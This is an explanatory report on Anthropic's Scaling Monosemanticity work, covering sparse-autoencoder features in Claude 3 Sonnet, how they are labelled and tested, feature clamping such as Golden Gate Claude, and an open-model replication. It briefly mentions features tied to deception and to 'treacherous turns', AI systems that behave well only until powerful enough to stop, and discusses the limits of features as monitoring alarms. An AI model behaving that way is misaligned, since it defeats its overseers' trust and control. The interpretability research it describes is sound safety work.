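# Abstract, multilingual and safety-relevant features found in Claude 3 Sonnet

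## How Claude 3 Sonnet's activations were split into features

Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model that Anthropic, an AI company, released on 4 March 2024 as its medium-sized commercial model. Like other language models, it predicts how a text continues by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers that have no obvious meaning to a person. On 21 May 2024, a team at the company published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which tried to make those numbers readable. The team rewrote the model's internal state at each point in a text as a sum of a few "features" from a set of up to 34 million. They argued that many of these features each stand for one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code.

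Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and many also responded to it in images, although the team had used only text to find them. Other features related to deception, flattery, prejudice or biological weapons. The team called these safety-relevant because they plausibly bear on ways a model could cause harm, but warned against concluding much from their existence alone. A model with a feature for lying has some internal trace of the concept, but it may or may not lie.

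The method came from work on much smaller networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out the underlying theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks with a handful of units. Two groups then tried the method on language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a model with a single layer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a model of commercial size until Anthropic tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper first appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the company's interpretability team publishes, and reached the preprint server arXiv two years later, on 28 May 2026.

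### Activations and neurons

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so that for one token

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + \mathbf{u}_\ell ,$$

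where $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{u}_\ell$ is that layer's contribution. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token is the model's activation there.

A neuron is a single unit inside a layer that outputs one number. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a model can't be understood by listing one concept for each neuron. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their 512-neuron, one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

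Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because there is no reason to expect any one of them to mean anything. Rotating the whole space of activations, and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it, would change the individual numbers but leave the model's outputs exactly the same. Elhage and colleagues made this argument for word vectors, and it holds to a first approximation for the residual stream too.

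### Concepts as directions

If concepts do not sit in single numbers, they may sit in patterns across many. The linear representation hypothesis makes this precise: a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the distance the activation extends along that direction gives the strength of the concept. When several concepts are present, their vectors add up,

$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots$$

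with a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a strength $a_i$ for each. The classic illustration comes from word vectors. Take the vector for "king", subtract the one for "man", add the one for "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. The rule that decides whether a concept is present in a text can be as complicated as one likes. Only the step from the concept to the vector has to be linear. The hypothesis also has a practical consequence, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) spells out: pushing an activation along a concept's direction should change what the model does.

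*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. For instance, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak form has a great deal of support, but it is hard to refute because it allows for features that are not directions.

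The results also depend on what a researcher chooses to look for. The survey describes an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, was only 62 to 75 percent accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white. It was 99 percent accurate at distinguishing "my" pieces from "your" pieces.

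Lee and colleagues list the Claude 3 Sonnet paper both among the studies that provide evidence for linear features and among those that assume linearity to justify their tools. Both listings are fair. The paper's method can only return directions, whatever shape the model's representations have, so the evidence for linearity has to come from later tests on those directions.

### More features than dimensions

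A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent the extra concepts by using directions that are almost perpendicular. When one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it then appears faintly present too, which is called interference. But most concepts are absent from most texts. If features are sparse in this sense, they rarely interfere with one another, and the extra features help the network more than the interference harms it.

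Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained small networks to compress several features into fewer numbers and then recover them using a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. When the features were common, a network with five features and two numbers typically kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions.

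In the simplest such arrangement, two features point in opposite directions along one line, and the network stores the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$, where neither feature is ever negative. When only one feature is present, its value can be recovered as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first or $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second. Recovery fails only when both are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variance of both, while a purely linear decoder can never recover more than half.

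It is less certain whether large language models use superposition. Polysemantic neurons first made the idea attractive, but they can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perfectly separate feature directions away from the neuron axes makes every neuron respond to a mixture of features, even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found that training can also favour polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and must handle four equally common situations, each with a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two situations, the network always splits its probability between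 two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues were similarly cautious about the theory they started from. They found it useful in practice but thought it had been tested little, and they considered it quite plausible that some features occupy several dimensions instead of one.

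### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses are roughly right, each activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to find that set from the activations alone. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. It requires recovering a long list of weights, one per direction, from a much shorter vector, which is possible only because nearly all the weights are zero.

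Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that learns to copy its input while using as few of its internal units as possible. Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing it over stronger algorithms. It can handle billions of data points, and a stronger algorithm might find patterns that the language model itself cannot access.

Before training, the team multiplies all activations by one constant, so that their average squared length equals $D$, the number of entries in the vector. Call a rescaled activation $\mathbf{x}$. The first layer of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a strength for each of $F$ features:

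$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right).$$

Each feature has its own list of weights $\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i$ and its own offset $b^{enc}_i$. The ReLU sets the strength to exactly zero whenever the weighted sum falls short, so a feature can be fully off. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{dec}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{dec}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{dec}_F + \mathbf{b}^{dec} .$$

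Here $\mathbf{w}^{dec}_i$ is the vector that feature $i$ contributes, and $\mathbf{b}^{dec}$ is a constant. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{w}^{dec}_i \rVert_2 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with the strength of each feature multiplied by the length of its decoder vector. Without the length, the autoencoder could lower the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the vectors long. In the 2023 work the team had prevented this by forcing every decoder vector to length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which set out the revised recipe a month before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, called the new penalty probably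 the most important improvement. With the length included, the activation of a feature is $a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\lVert \mathbf{w}^{dec}_i \rVert_2$, and its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder vector scaled to length one.

A made-up two-dimensional example shows how the sparsity penalty affects which features are used. Suppose a dictionary has the unit directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(1.2, 1.6)$. Strengths of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two directions rebuild the activation exactly, with a penalty of $1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8$. A strength of 2 on the third direction alone also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of only 2, so training favors the third direction. The encoder must then keep the $(1, 0)$ feature inactive on this input. It can do so with the weights $(1, -0.75)$, which give $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$ here and 1 on the input $(1, 0)$. The weights that detect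 a feature can therefore differ from the direction the feature contributes.

The same example shows two weaknesses. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the full strength of 2 on the third direction gives a total loss of 0.80, whereas a strength of 1.8 leaves a small copying error but lowers the total to 0.76. The penalty therefore leads the autoencoder to report features as weaker than they are. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged this effect, called shrinkage, and believed it significantly harmed their results. The second weakness is more fundamental. The loss doesn't show whether the language model uses the third direction as a unit, or had two separate concepts present at once that the autoencoder combined into one entry to reduce the penalty. Training for sparsity relies on an assumption about what the model's own parts look like, and a low loss can't confirm that assumption. Shi and colleagues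 cite a 2026 result that gives further reason for caution, in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

The number $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Anthropic tested different values on the residual stream of a four-layer model, using 131,072 features. At $\lambda = 2$, about 82 features were active on an average token and the normalised copying error was 0.10. At $\lambda = 10$, the count fell to 9 and the error rose to 0.25. For Claude 3 Sonnet the team used $\lambda = 5$, which is meaningful only with the rescaling of activations described above.

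### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Each trained autoencoder is a dictionary whose entries are features. The team named each dictionary after its rounded size and gave each feature an ID made up of the dictionary's name and a number, so 34M/31164353 is a feature in the largest dictionary. Training gives a feature a number and a direction but no name. A person or another model adds a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", after looking at the text on which the feature activates. The label is a hypothesis and needs to be scored separately.

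| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Alive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A dead feature is one that never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. Because many of its features are dead, the largest dictionary has considerably fewer working features than its name suggests, so it can cover fewer concepts. The same team had reported fewer than 1 percent dead features on smaller models, so the problem seems to have come with size. They expected better training procedures to reduce it.

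All three dictionaries describe activations from the residual stream halfway through the model's layers. The team chose the residual stream partly because its vectors are shorter than those inside the layers, so training on them takes less computation. They also expected the middle of the model to hold the more abstract concepts, after the early layers have processed spelling and word forms and before the late layers predict the next token. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier found that the advantage of sparse autoencoders over other decompositions shrank towards the last layers of their small models. A further reason was that a model may spread one feature over several layers. The residual stream adds up the contributions of all earlier layers, which helps with this, but the dictionaries still miss whatever later layers contribute to a feature.

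Anthropic trained the dictionaries only on text similar to parts of the model's initial training data. This data contained no images and no conversations between a user and an assistant, although the model studied was the finished commercial version, which is used mainly for such conversations. Features that matter mostly in chat may therefore be missing or poorly formed. But when a feature responds sensibly to a photograph or a user's question, the dictionary cannot have learned this from its training examples.

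On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, out of as many as 34 million. The activations reconstructed from these features captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders cannot work out how many features there were per dimension. The model's weights are not public either, so they cannot repeat the training.

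To decide how long to train the 34M dictionary, the team fitted scaling laws, which are curves that predict the result of a large run from smaller ones. As computation increased, the loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. The team considered the loss a useful but imperfect stand-in for quality.

### Clamping a feature

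Observing when a feature activates shows what it correlates with. To test whether the model uses the feature, the team clamped it, meaning they held it at a chosen value while the model ran, and looked at what the model wrote. Clamping is one form of steering, the practice of altering a model's activations to change its behaviour.

The procedure starts by splitting the activation into the autoencoder's copy and whatever the copy misses,

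$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e} .$$

In the copy, the team replaces the activation $a_i$ of one feature by a fixed value $c$ and leaves every other feature as it was. Then they add the error $\mathbf{e}$ back unchanged and let the remaining layers run on the result. Written out, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The intervention therefore moves the activations along a single direction, and it changes nothing if $c$ equals the feature's natural activation. Keeping the error guarantees this. Without it, the model would also lose up to a third of the variation in its activations, and no one could tell which part of a change in behaviour came from the feature. The team applied the replacement at every token, in both the user's prompt and the model's answer.

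*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives values of $c$ as multiples of the feature's highest activation on the dictionary's training data, so "five times its maximum" means five times that activation. Negative values, which the encoder never produces, push the activation in the opposite direction. Most experiments used multiples between −10 and 10.

Clamping a feature usually had interesting effects only at values beyond any in the training data. The team suspected that this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, so a feature clamped alone needs a more extreme value to make up for the others. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over. The range that is strong enough to have a visible effect but weak enough for the model to keep writing sentences differs from feature to feature.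 Clamping also puts the model in states that ordinary text seldom or never produces, so a clamping result shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that it does so in normal use.

Some evidence about features at ordinary strengths came from a preliminary experiment by Jack Lindsey in Anthropic's April 2024 update. Lindsey zeroed or doubled active features in a four-layer model and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. Compared with other disturbances of the activations, changing the features had a larger effect than expected by chance. This suggests that feature directions matter as a group in a small model, but it doesn't show what any particular one does.

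The best-known case of clamping in Claude 3 Sonnet is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353. Its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge. According to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, when asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was an AI model and had none. With the feature clamped to 10 times its maximum activation, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". The team had chosen the label from texts about the bridge, but it also predicted the model's answer to a question unrelated to bridges. For 24 hours in the week of the announcement, anyone could try the altered model on Anthropic's website. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend paying the bridge toll.

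## Reading a feature from the text that activates it

To label features, Templeton and colleagues ran passages from two standard research collections, The Pile and the web archive Common Crawl, through Claude 3 Sonnet and recorded where each feature activated and how strongly. They looked at the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly, and at random passages from evenly spaced activation ranges between the maximum and zero. The label describes what those passages seem to have in common.

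The team used four simple features to show how to read a feature from the text that activates it. One is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The passages that most strongly activate 34M/9493533 include recommendations of neuroscience books, and the feature is labeled "brain sciences". Feature 1M/887839 activates on remarks about the Louvre, the Alamo and the pyramids, and is labeled "monuments and popular tourist attractions". Feature 1M/3 activates on passages about subways, tunnels and bridges, and is labeled "transit infrastructure".

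This last label shows that a feature's examples can fit more than one description. Of the five passages that the paper prints for 1M/3, one calls a railway bridge a choke point, another says the same of the tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, and a third concerns the approaches to bridges and tunnels when people are trying to leave. "Bottlenecks on a route" would fit these three at least as well. The feature also activates on ferries and even wormholes, which favours a broader label, but the five passages alone don't show that.

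Some features stand for a single person, such as Margaret Thatcher, Amelia Earhart or Rosalind Franklin, and activate on the person's name, descriptions of the person and the surrounding history. Features for countries such as Rwanda, Belgium and Iceland behave the same way. A few features respond to a particular position in a list rather than to a topic, whether the items are numbers, letters or names beginning with J. These features stay inactive on the first line of such a text, probably because nothing indicates that the text contains lists until the second line.

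The two text collections, like the dictionaries' training data, contain none of Claude's conversations with users, so a feature that matters mainly in chat gets its label from other kinds of text.

### The specificity test

A label that fits 20 passages may not fit the rest. In the 2023 work on a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues had tested features for simple sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, where a calculation can tell how likely a text is to belong to the set. No such calculation exists for a discussion of neuroscience. Templeton and colleagues instead asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model of the same generation, to compare the label with the text. It rated about 1,000 activations of each of the four features on this scale:

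| Score | How the label relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating words |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating words, or related to the text close by |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating words |

Strong activations scored high for all four features, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The brain sciences feature activates weakly on text about psychology and philosophy, and the transit feature does so on assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

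The team offered several explanations for this decline and did not choose between them. A feature's strength might encode how confident the model is that the concept is present. It might instead reflect how central an example is, so that the bridge itself activates the feature more strongly than a nearby landmark does. The autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, or features with overlapping directions might interfere with one another inside the model. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths.

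It is hard to tell whether the assembly instructions are noise or part of what the feature represents. They look like noise if the feature stands for transit infrastructure. But tunnels, wormholes and holes for machine parts are all things that something passes through, so the feature may stand for that broader idea, with transport as the most common case in ordinary text.

Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about the weak activations. They had found that rounding small values down to zero could improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. They also argued that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable for a single feature, since its contribution to the residual stream grows in proportion to its strength, but activation strength is a poor guide for comparing different features. On two prompts that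 the team studied in detail, the correlation between a feature's activation strength and how much ablating it changed the output was only about 0.12.

The team chose the four features because they were easy to describe, which makes the ratings more reliable, and checked some of the ratings by hand. They did not present the four as typical. The test therefore supports the claim that features this clean exist in a large model, but it does not show how common they are.

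### What specificity leaves out

Specificity covers only one side of the relation between a feature and its label. The other side is sensitivity:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

Statisticians usually call this specificity "precision" and this sensitivity "recall". In medical testing, "specificity" has a different meaning. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 passages about some concept, and a feature activates on 100 of them and on 5 unrelated passages. Its specificity is 100 out of 105, or about 95 percent, while its sensitivity is 10 percent. This feature would score very well on the rubric, because the rater only sees text on which the feature activated.

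The difference between specificity and sensitivity matters to anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. If a deception feature has high specificity, its activation is good evidence that the text involves deception. But if we don't know its sensitivity, we can't conclude anything when it stays inactive.

Templeton and colleagues did not measure sensitivity because they saw no rigorous way to do it at scale. It is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, for example towards the most obvious cases. More fundamentally, a feature may stand for something narrower than its label, in which case it will fail to activate on text chosen to match the label, even if it responds perfectly to its own concept. They expected this problem to be worse for more abstract features. They ran only a basic check, using the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several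 languages.

Two months later, in its July 2024 research update, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search existing text for each of the four concepts, instead of generating new text, and rate its relevance from 0 to 10. Recognising a concept is easier than producing all the ways people mention it. For each concept, the model rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, or about 20 million tokens. A feature passed the test on a relevant snippet if it was active anywhere in the snippet.

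Even this much text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge too rarely for a measurement. For the other three features, the researchers concluded that the loose concepts in the labels did not describe the features perfectly. They found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic such as brain science, so one may be inactive where another is active. They could not tell whether this explained all the gaps. They asked readers to treat the update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

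In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) describe a way to test thousands of features without labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate it. They applied this method to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

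Most features scored well, but of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. To check whether the writing model was at fault, the researchers mixed 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples and showed them to people who did not know which was which. These judges rated 79 percent of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 percent of the passages that did activate it.

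About 6 percent of the interpretable features tested had poor sensitivity, but the test left out most of the dictionary. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled met the conditions for testing, which included activating on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens. A feature as rare as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge would probably not qualify.

Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew from about 65,000 to a million features. One known cause is feature absorption. A dictionary may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Because training rewards using few features at once, the mathematics feature stays off when the algebra feature is on. A person reading the mathematics feature's examples would still label it "mathematics" and have no reason to suspect that it misses algebra.

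### Features and neurons

Templeton and colleagues compared randomly chosen features with neurons to find out what a typical feature is like. They first checked whether features merely copied the activity of single neurons in earlier layers, which would make the dictionary unnecessary. For a random subset of features in the 1M dictionary, they calculated the correlation with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82 percent of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which means it accounted for at most 9 percent of the variance in the feature. The team also inspected a random set of best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning between them and the features.

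This shows that most features are not copies of single neurons, but it does not show that the features mean anything, since a randomly chosen direction would probably not match any single neuron either. The more informative comparison tested how easy features and neurons are to label, using an automated procedure from the 2023 work. A language model, here Claude 3 Opus, reads passages on which a feature or neuron activates and writes a label. It then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature or neuron will activate at each token of new passages. The score is higher when the predictions are closer to the real activations.

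On average, 100 random features scored significantly higher than 100 random neurons. Random features also scored higher on the specificity rubric than neurons from the previous layer. In a separate manual inspection of 50 features and 50 neurons, the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

These results are better evidence about the dictionaries than the four chosen examples, because nobody picked the features for their clarity. But neurons are an easy baseline to beat, since most of them are polysemantic. A higher average score also doesn't show what share of the features have reliable labels. A feature can score badly because it has no clear meaning or because its label is bad, and the score alone doesn't show which.

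### A repetition on an open model

Outsiders cannot run these tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, but they can run similar ones on open models. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did so in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Their features came from Llama Scope, a public set of 32 dictionaries, one for the residual stream after each of the model's layers, with 32,768 features per dictionary. The tools came from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such dictionaries, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels. Feature IDs in this study give the layer and then the number, as in 18/9463.

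The researchers reproduced the basic results. Feature 18/9463 is labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a paragraph about a café, it activated on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "ristretto" or "crema", and it also activated on German and Japanese translations. The researchers then wrote four sentences for each score on Anthropic's rubric, ranging from one about quantum fluctuations to one about a cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse. Both the highest and the average activation rose with each step up the scale. Because this test started from text and measured the activation, whereas Anthropic's started from activations and rated the text, it also provides some evidence about sensitivity, although from only 16 sentences.

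Steering also worked. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with the coffee feature at a coefficient of 2, the completion was coffee. Some more abstract features also behaved as their labels predicted. With a feature for regret and mourning at a coefficient of 10, the model continued a sentence about the best thing that ever happened to the speaker with "the day I lost my sight".

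These coefficients are not comparable with the multiples of a feature's maximum used for Claude 3 Sonnet. According to the study's appendix, they multiply the feature's vector directly, so the same coefficient can be mild for one feature and extreme for another.

### Labels that failed

Ronge and colleagues also found features whose labels were wrong. For example, feature 18/14711 is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it activates just as well on the exposure of a photograph. Steering confirmed this, as the model avoided the word "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings when the feature was set to −10. The feature seems to activate on the word in all its senses, while the label covers only some.

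Another feature, 29/30028, has the label "references to coffee" but activates on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers set it to −20 and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had written "coffin" before. A feature in layer 18 with a label about Morocco also activates on "Morrison", "morsel" and "moral". Ronge and colleagues argue that such features undermine the whole approach, which is meant to find concepts rather than strings of letters.

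In the study's appendix, feature 29/30028 still made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at coefficients from 10 to 30, so its effect on the output partly fits the original label. The appendix also shows that the well-behaved coffee feature, 18/9463, activates on the word "Coffin" when it stands alone. Position in the model may matter too, because layer 29 is close to the end, just before the model outputs its next token, and features for pieces of words are less surprising there. Position does not explain the exposure and Morocco features, which come from near the middle of the model, the region that Anthropic chose for Claude 3 Sonnet.

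The researchers also found that feature 15/3179, labelled as being about climate change, was active on almost 97 percent of all tokens. Other features activated far more strongly on the marker that opens every text than on any word. The labels did not reveal this, because a labelling model can usually find a topic in the passages it is given. Templeton and colleagues mention that several features in Claude 3 Sonnet also activate strongly on this marker, and they excluded these features when looking for those relevant to an answer.

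### Five features for coffee

Layer 18 of Llama has five features whose labels mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues tested whether the labels help tell them apart. For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that should suit it best, such as "Latte art" for café culture or "Merlot" for wine and coffee, and added up each feature's rescaled activations over each set of ten. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have had the highest total on its own set.

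| Label that the words should suit | Total for the feature with that label | Highest total, and the feature that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38, coffee-related experiences |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02, the same feature |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81, cafés and coffee culture |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18, the same feature |
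| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16, coffee and related terms |

The expected feature came first on two of the five sets, where chance would give one. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels are unfit for telling the features apart. That conclusion is fair, but the test cannot show that the features themselves are duplicates, because it used isolated words and phrases. In another experiment, the same researchers found that the wine-and-coffee feature hardly depends on the drink. It does not activate on the word "coffee" alone, but it does activate after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison. In August 2024, Anthropic's researchers had reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that dictionaries contain clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts. The five coffee features may be such a cluster,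 with labels that name the shared topic but omit the contexts.

Across all 32 layers, more than 150 features have labels that mention coffee, and three share the label "references to coffee". Steering with these three at a coefficient of 5 had very different effects. The feature in layer 6 made the model just repeat the word "coffee", the one in layer 19 produced fluent sentences about coffee, and the one in layer 29 left the margarita in place. This is less of a problem for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, because they all describe a single layer.

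### Unpredictable steering

Steering did not always have the expected effect, even when the feature's label was sensible. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health gave coffee at 5, tea at 6 and broken sentences at 8. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird at every reported strength. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, steering in late layers tended to have little effect, and the middle layers generally worked best.

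Some of this may be chance. The researchers generated text with some randomness and show one 70-token continuation for each setting. They print two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", one about recipes for mojitos and the other about memories of drinking them, so the text can change without steering. A switch from baseball to soccer in a single sample is weak evidence that steering caused it. The robin is stronger evidence because it appeared at three different steering strengths.

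Ronge and colleagues conclude from these cases that researchers should worry less about what a feature represents and more about whether they can predict the effects of manipulating it. They compare this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on patients' outcomes without a full account of how the drugs work. They also cite the weak correlation between activation and ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet, which suggests that the text that activates a feature is a poor guide to the feature's influence. This is a good argument for researchers who want to control a model through its features, but those who want to monitor a model still have to know when a feature activates and when it fails to.

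### From 32,000 features to 34 million

Ronge and colleagues assume that different models learn broadly similar features, so that results on Llama are evidence about Claude. They looked at selected cases and did not estimate how often labels fail. They argue that even a few failures that are easy to find should worry anyone who plans to rely on the method for safety. This argument holds whatever the failure rate, but we can't infer from it how many labels in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries are wrong.

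The 34M dictionary has 1,024 times as many entries as each Llama dictionary, and even its roughly 12 million alive features are more than 350 times as many as the entries in one Llama dictionary. A small dictionary has few entries for any one word, so a single feature for "exposure" may have to cover both hazards and photography, while a larger dictionary has room for a feature for each. Templeton and colleagues saw something similar with places, where one San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. Features with mixed meanings are therefore probably less common in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, although a split by place does not prove that the senses of a word split too.

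The other problems are likely to get worse as dictionaries grow. Eleven features for San Francisco are presumably harder to tell apart by their labels than five for coffee. If the decline in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured continues beyond a million features, a typical feature in the 34M dictionary will fail to activate on more of the text that its label seems to cover.

Labelling errors do not obviously depend on size, since the model that writes the labels sees only a handful of passages in either case. The four simple features of Claude 3 Sonnet are less likely to be mislabelled because people checked them against many more activations and, in some cases, by clamping. Most features were not checked this way. Claude wrote most of the descriptions in the paper's appendix of additional safety-relevant features. In the main text, feature 34M/29589962 is called "treacherous turns",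 a phrase from discussions of AI systems that behave well only until they are powerful enough to stop doing so. Its description in the appendix is "people exposing their true goals after a triggering event", and the passages that activate it include complaints about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market.

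## Tests in other languages and on images

A translation keeps the subject of a sentence but changes nearly all of its words, so it can show whether a feature responds to a concept or only to a spelling. Templeton and colleagues ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through Claude 3 Sonnet in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They first removed any English in parentheses, which could have given the subject away. In all six languages, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

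This test was hard to pass by accident. The dictionary has about 12 million alive features, and averaging over a whole sentence favours those that stay active from word to word, as features for the language itself presumably do. The bridge's name also varies between languages. The Greek, Japanese and Korean sentences begin by spelling out the sound of the English words "Golden Gate", while the Russian one translates them and the Chinese one uses the characters for "gold" and "gate". A feature tied to the sound of the English name would not have responded to the Russian or Chinese name.

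The test covers only one famous landmark, with one sentence per language. The sentences also name the strait that the bridge crosses or the city at its end, which may have helped activate the feature. The team did not report trying a sentence about another bridge in San Francisco, which would have shown how much the feature depends on this particular bridge. They describe the activations as strong but give only the ranking, so the feature could be much weaker in Vietnamese than in English and still rank first.

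Two other features provide similar evidence for bridges in general. The team listed the five features that activate most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranks first, followed by 34M/17589304, which activates on the word "bridge" in several languages, including the Russian "мост". The fourth, 34M/21213725, activates on the word when it is part of a bridge's name, as in the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke". Of the remaining two, one responds to phrases containing "Golden Gate" and the other to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. These descriptions come from the passages that activate the features, and the team did not check them with matched translations.

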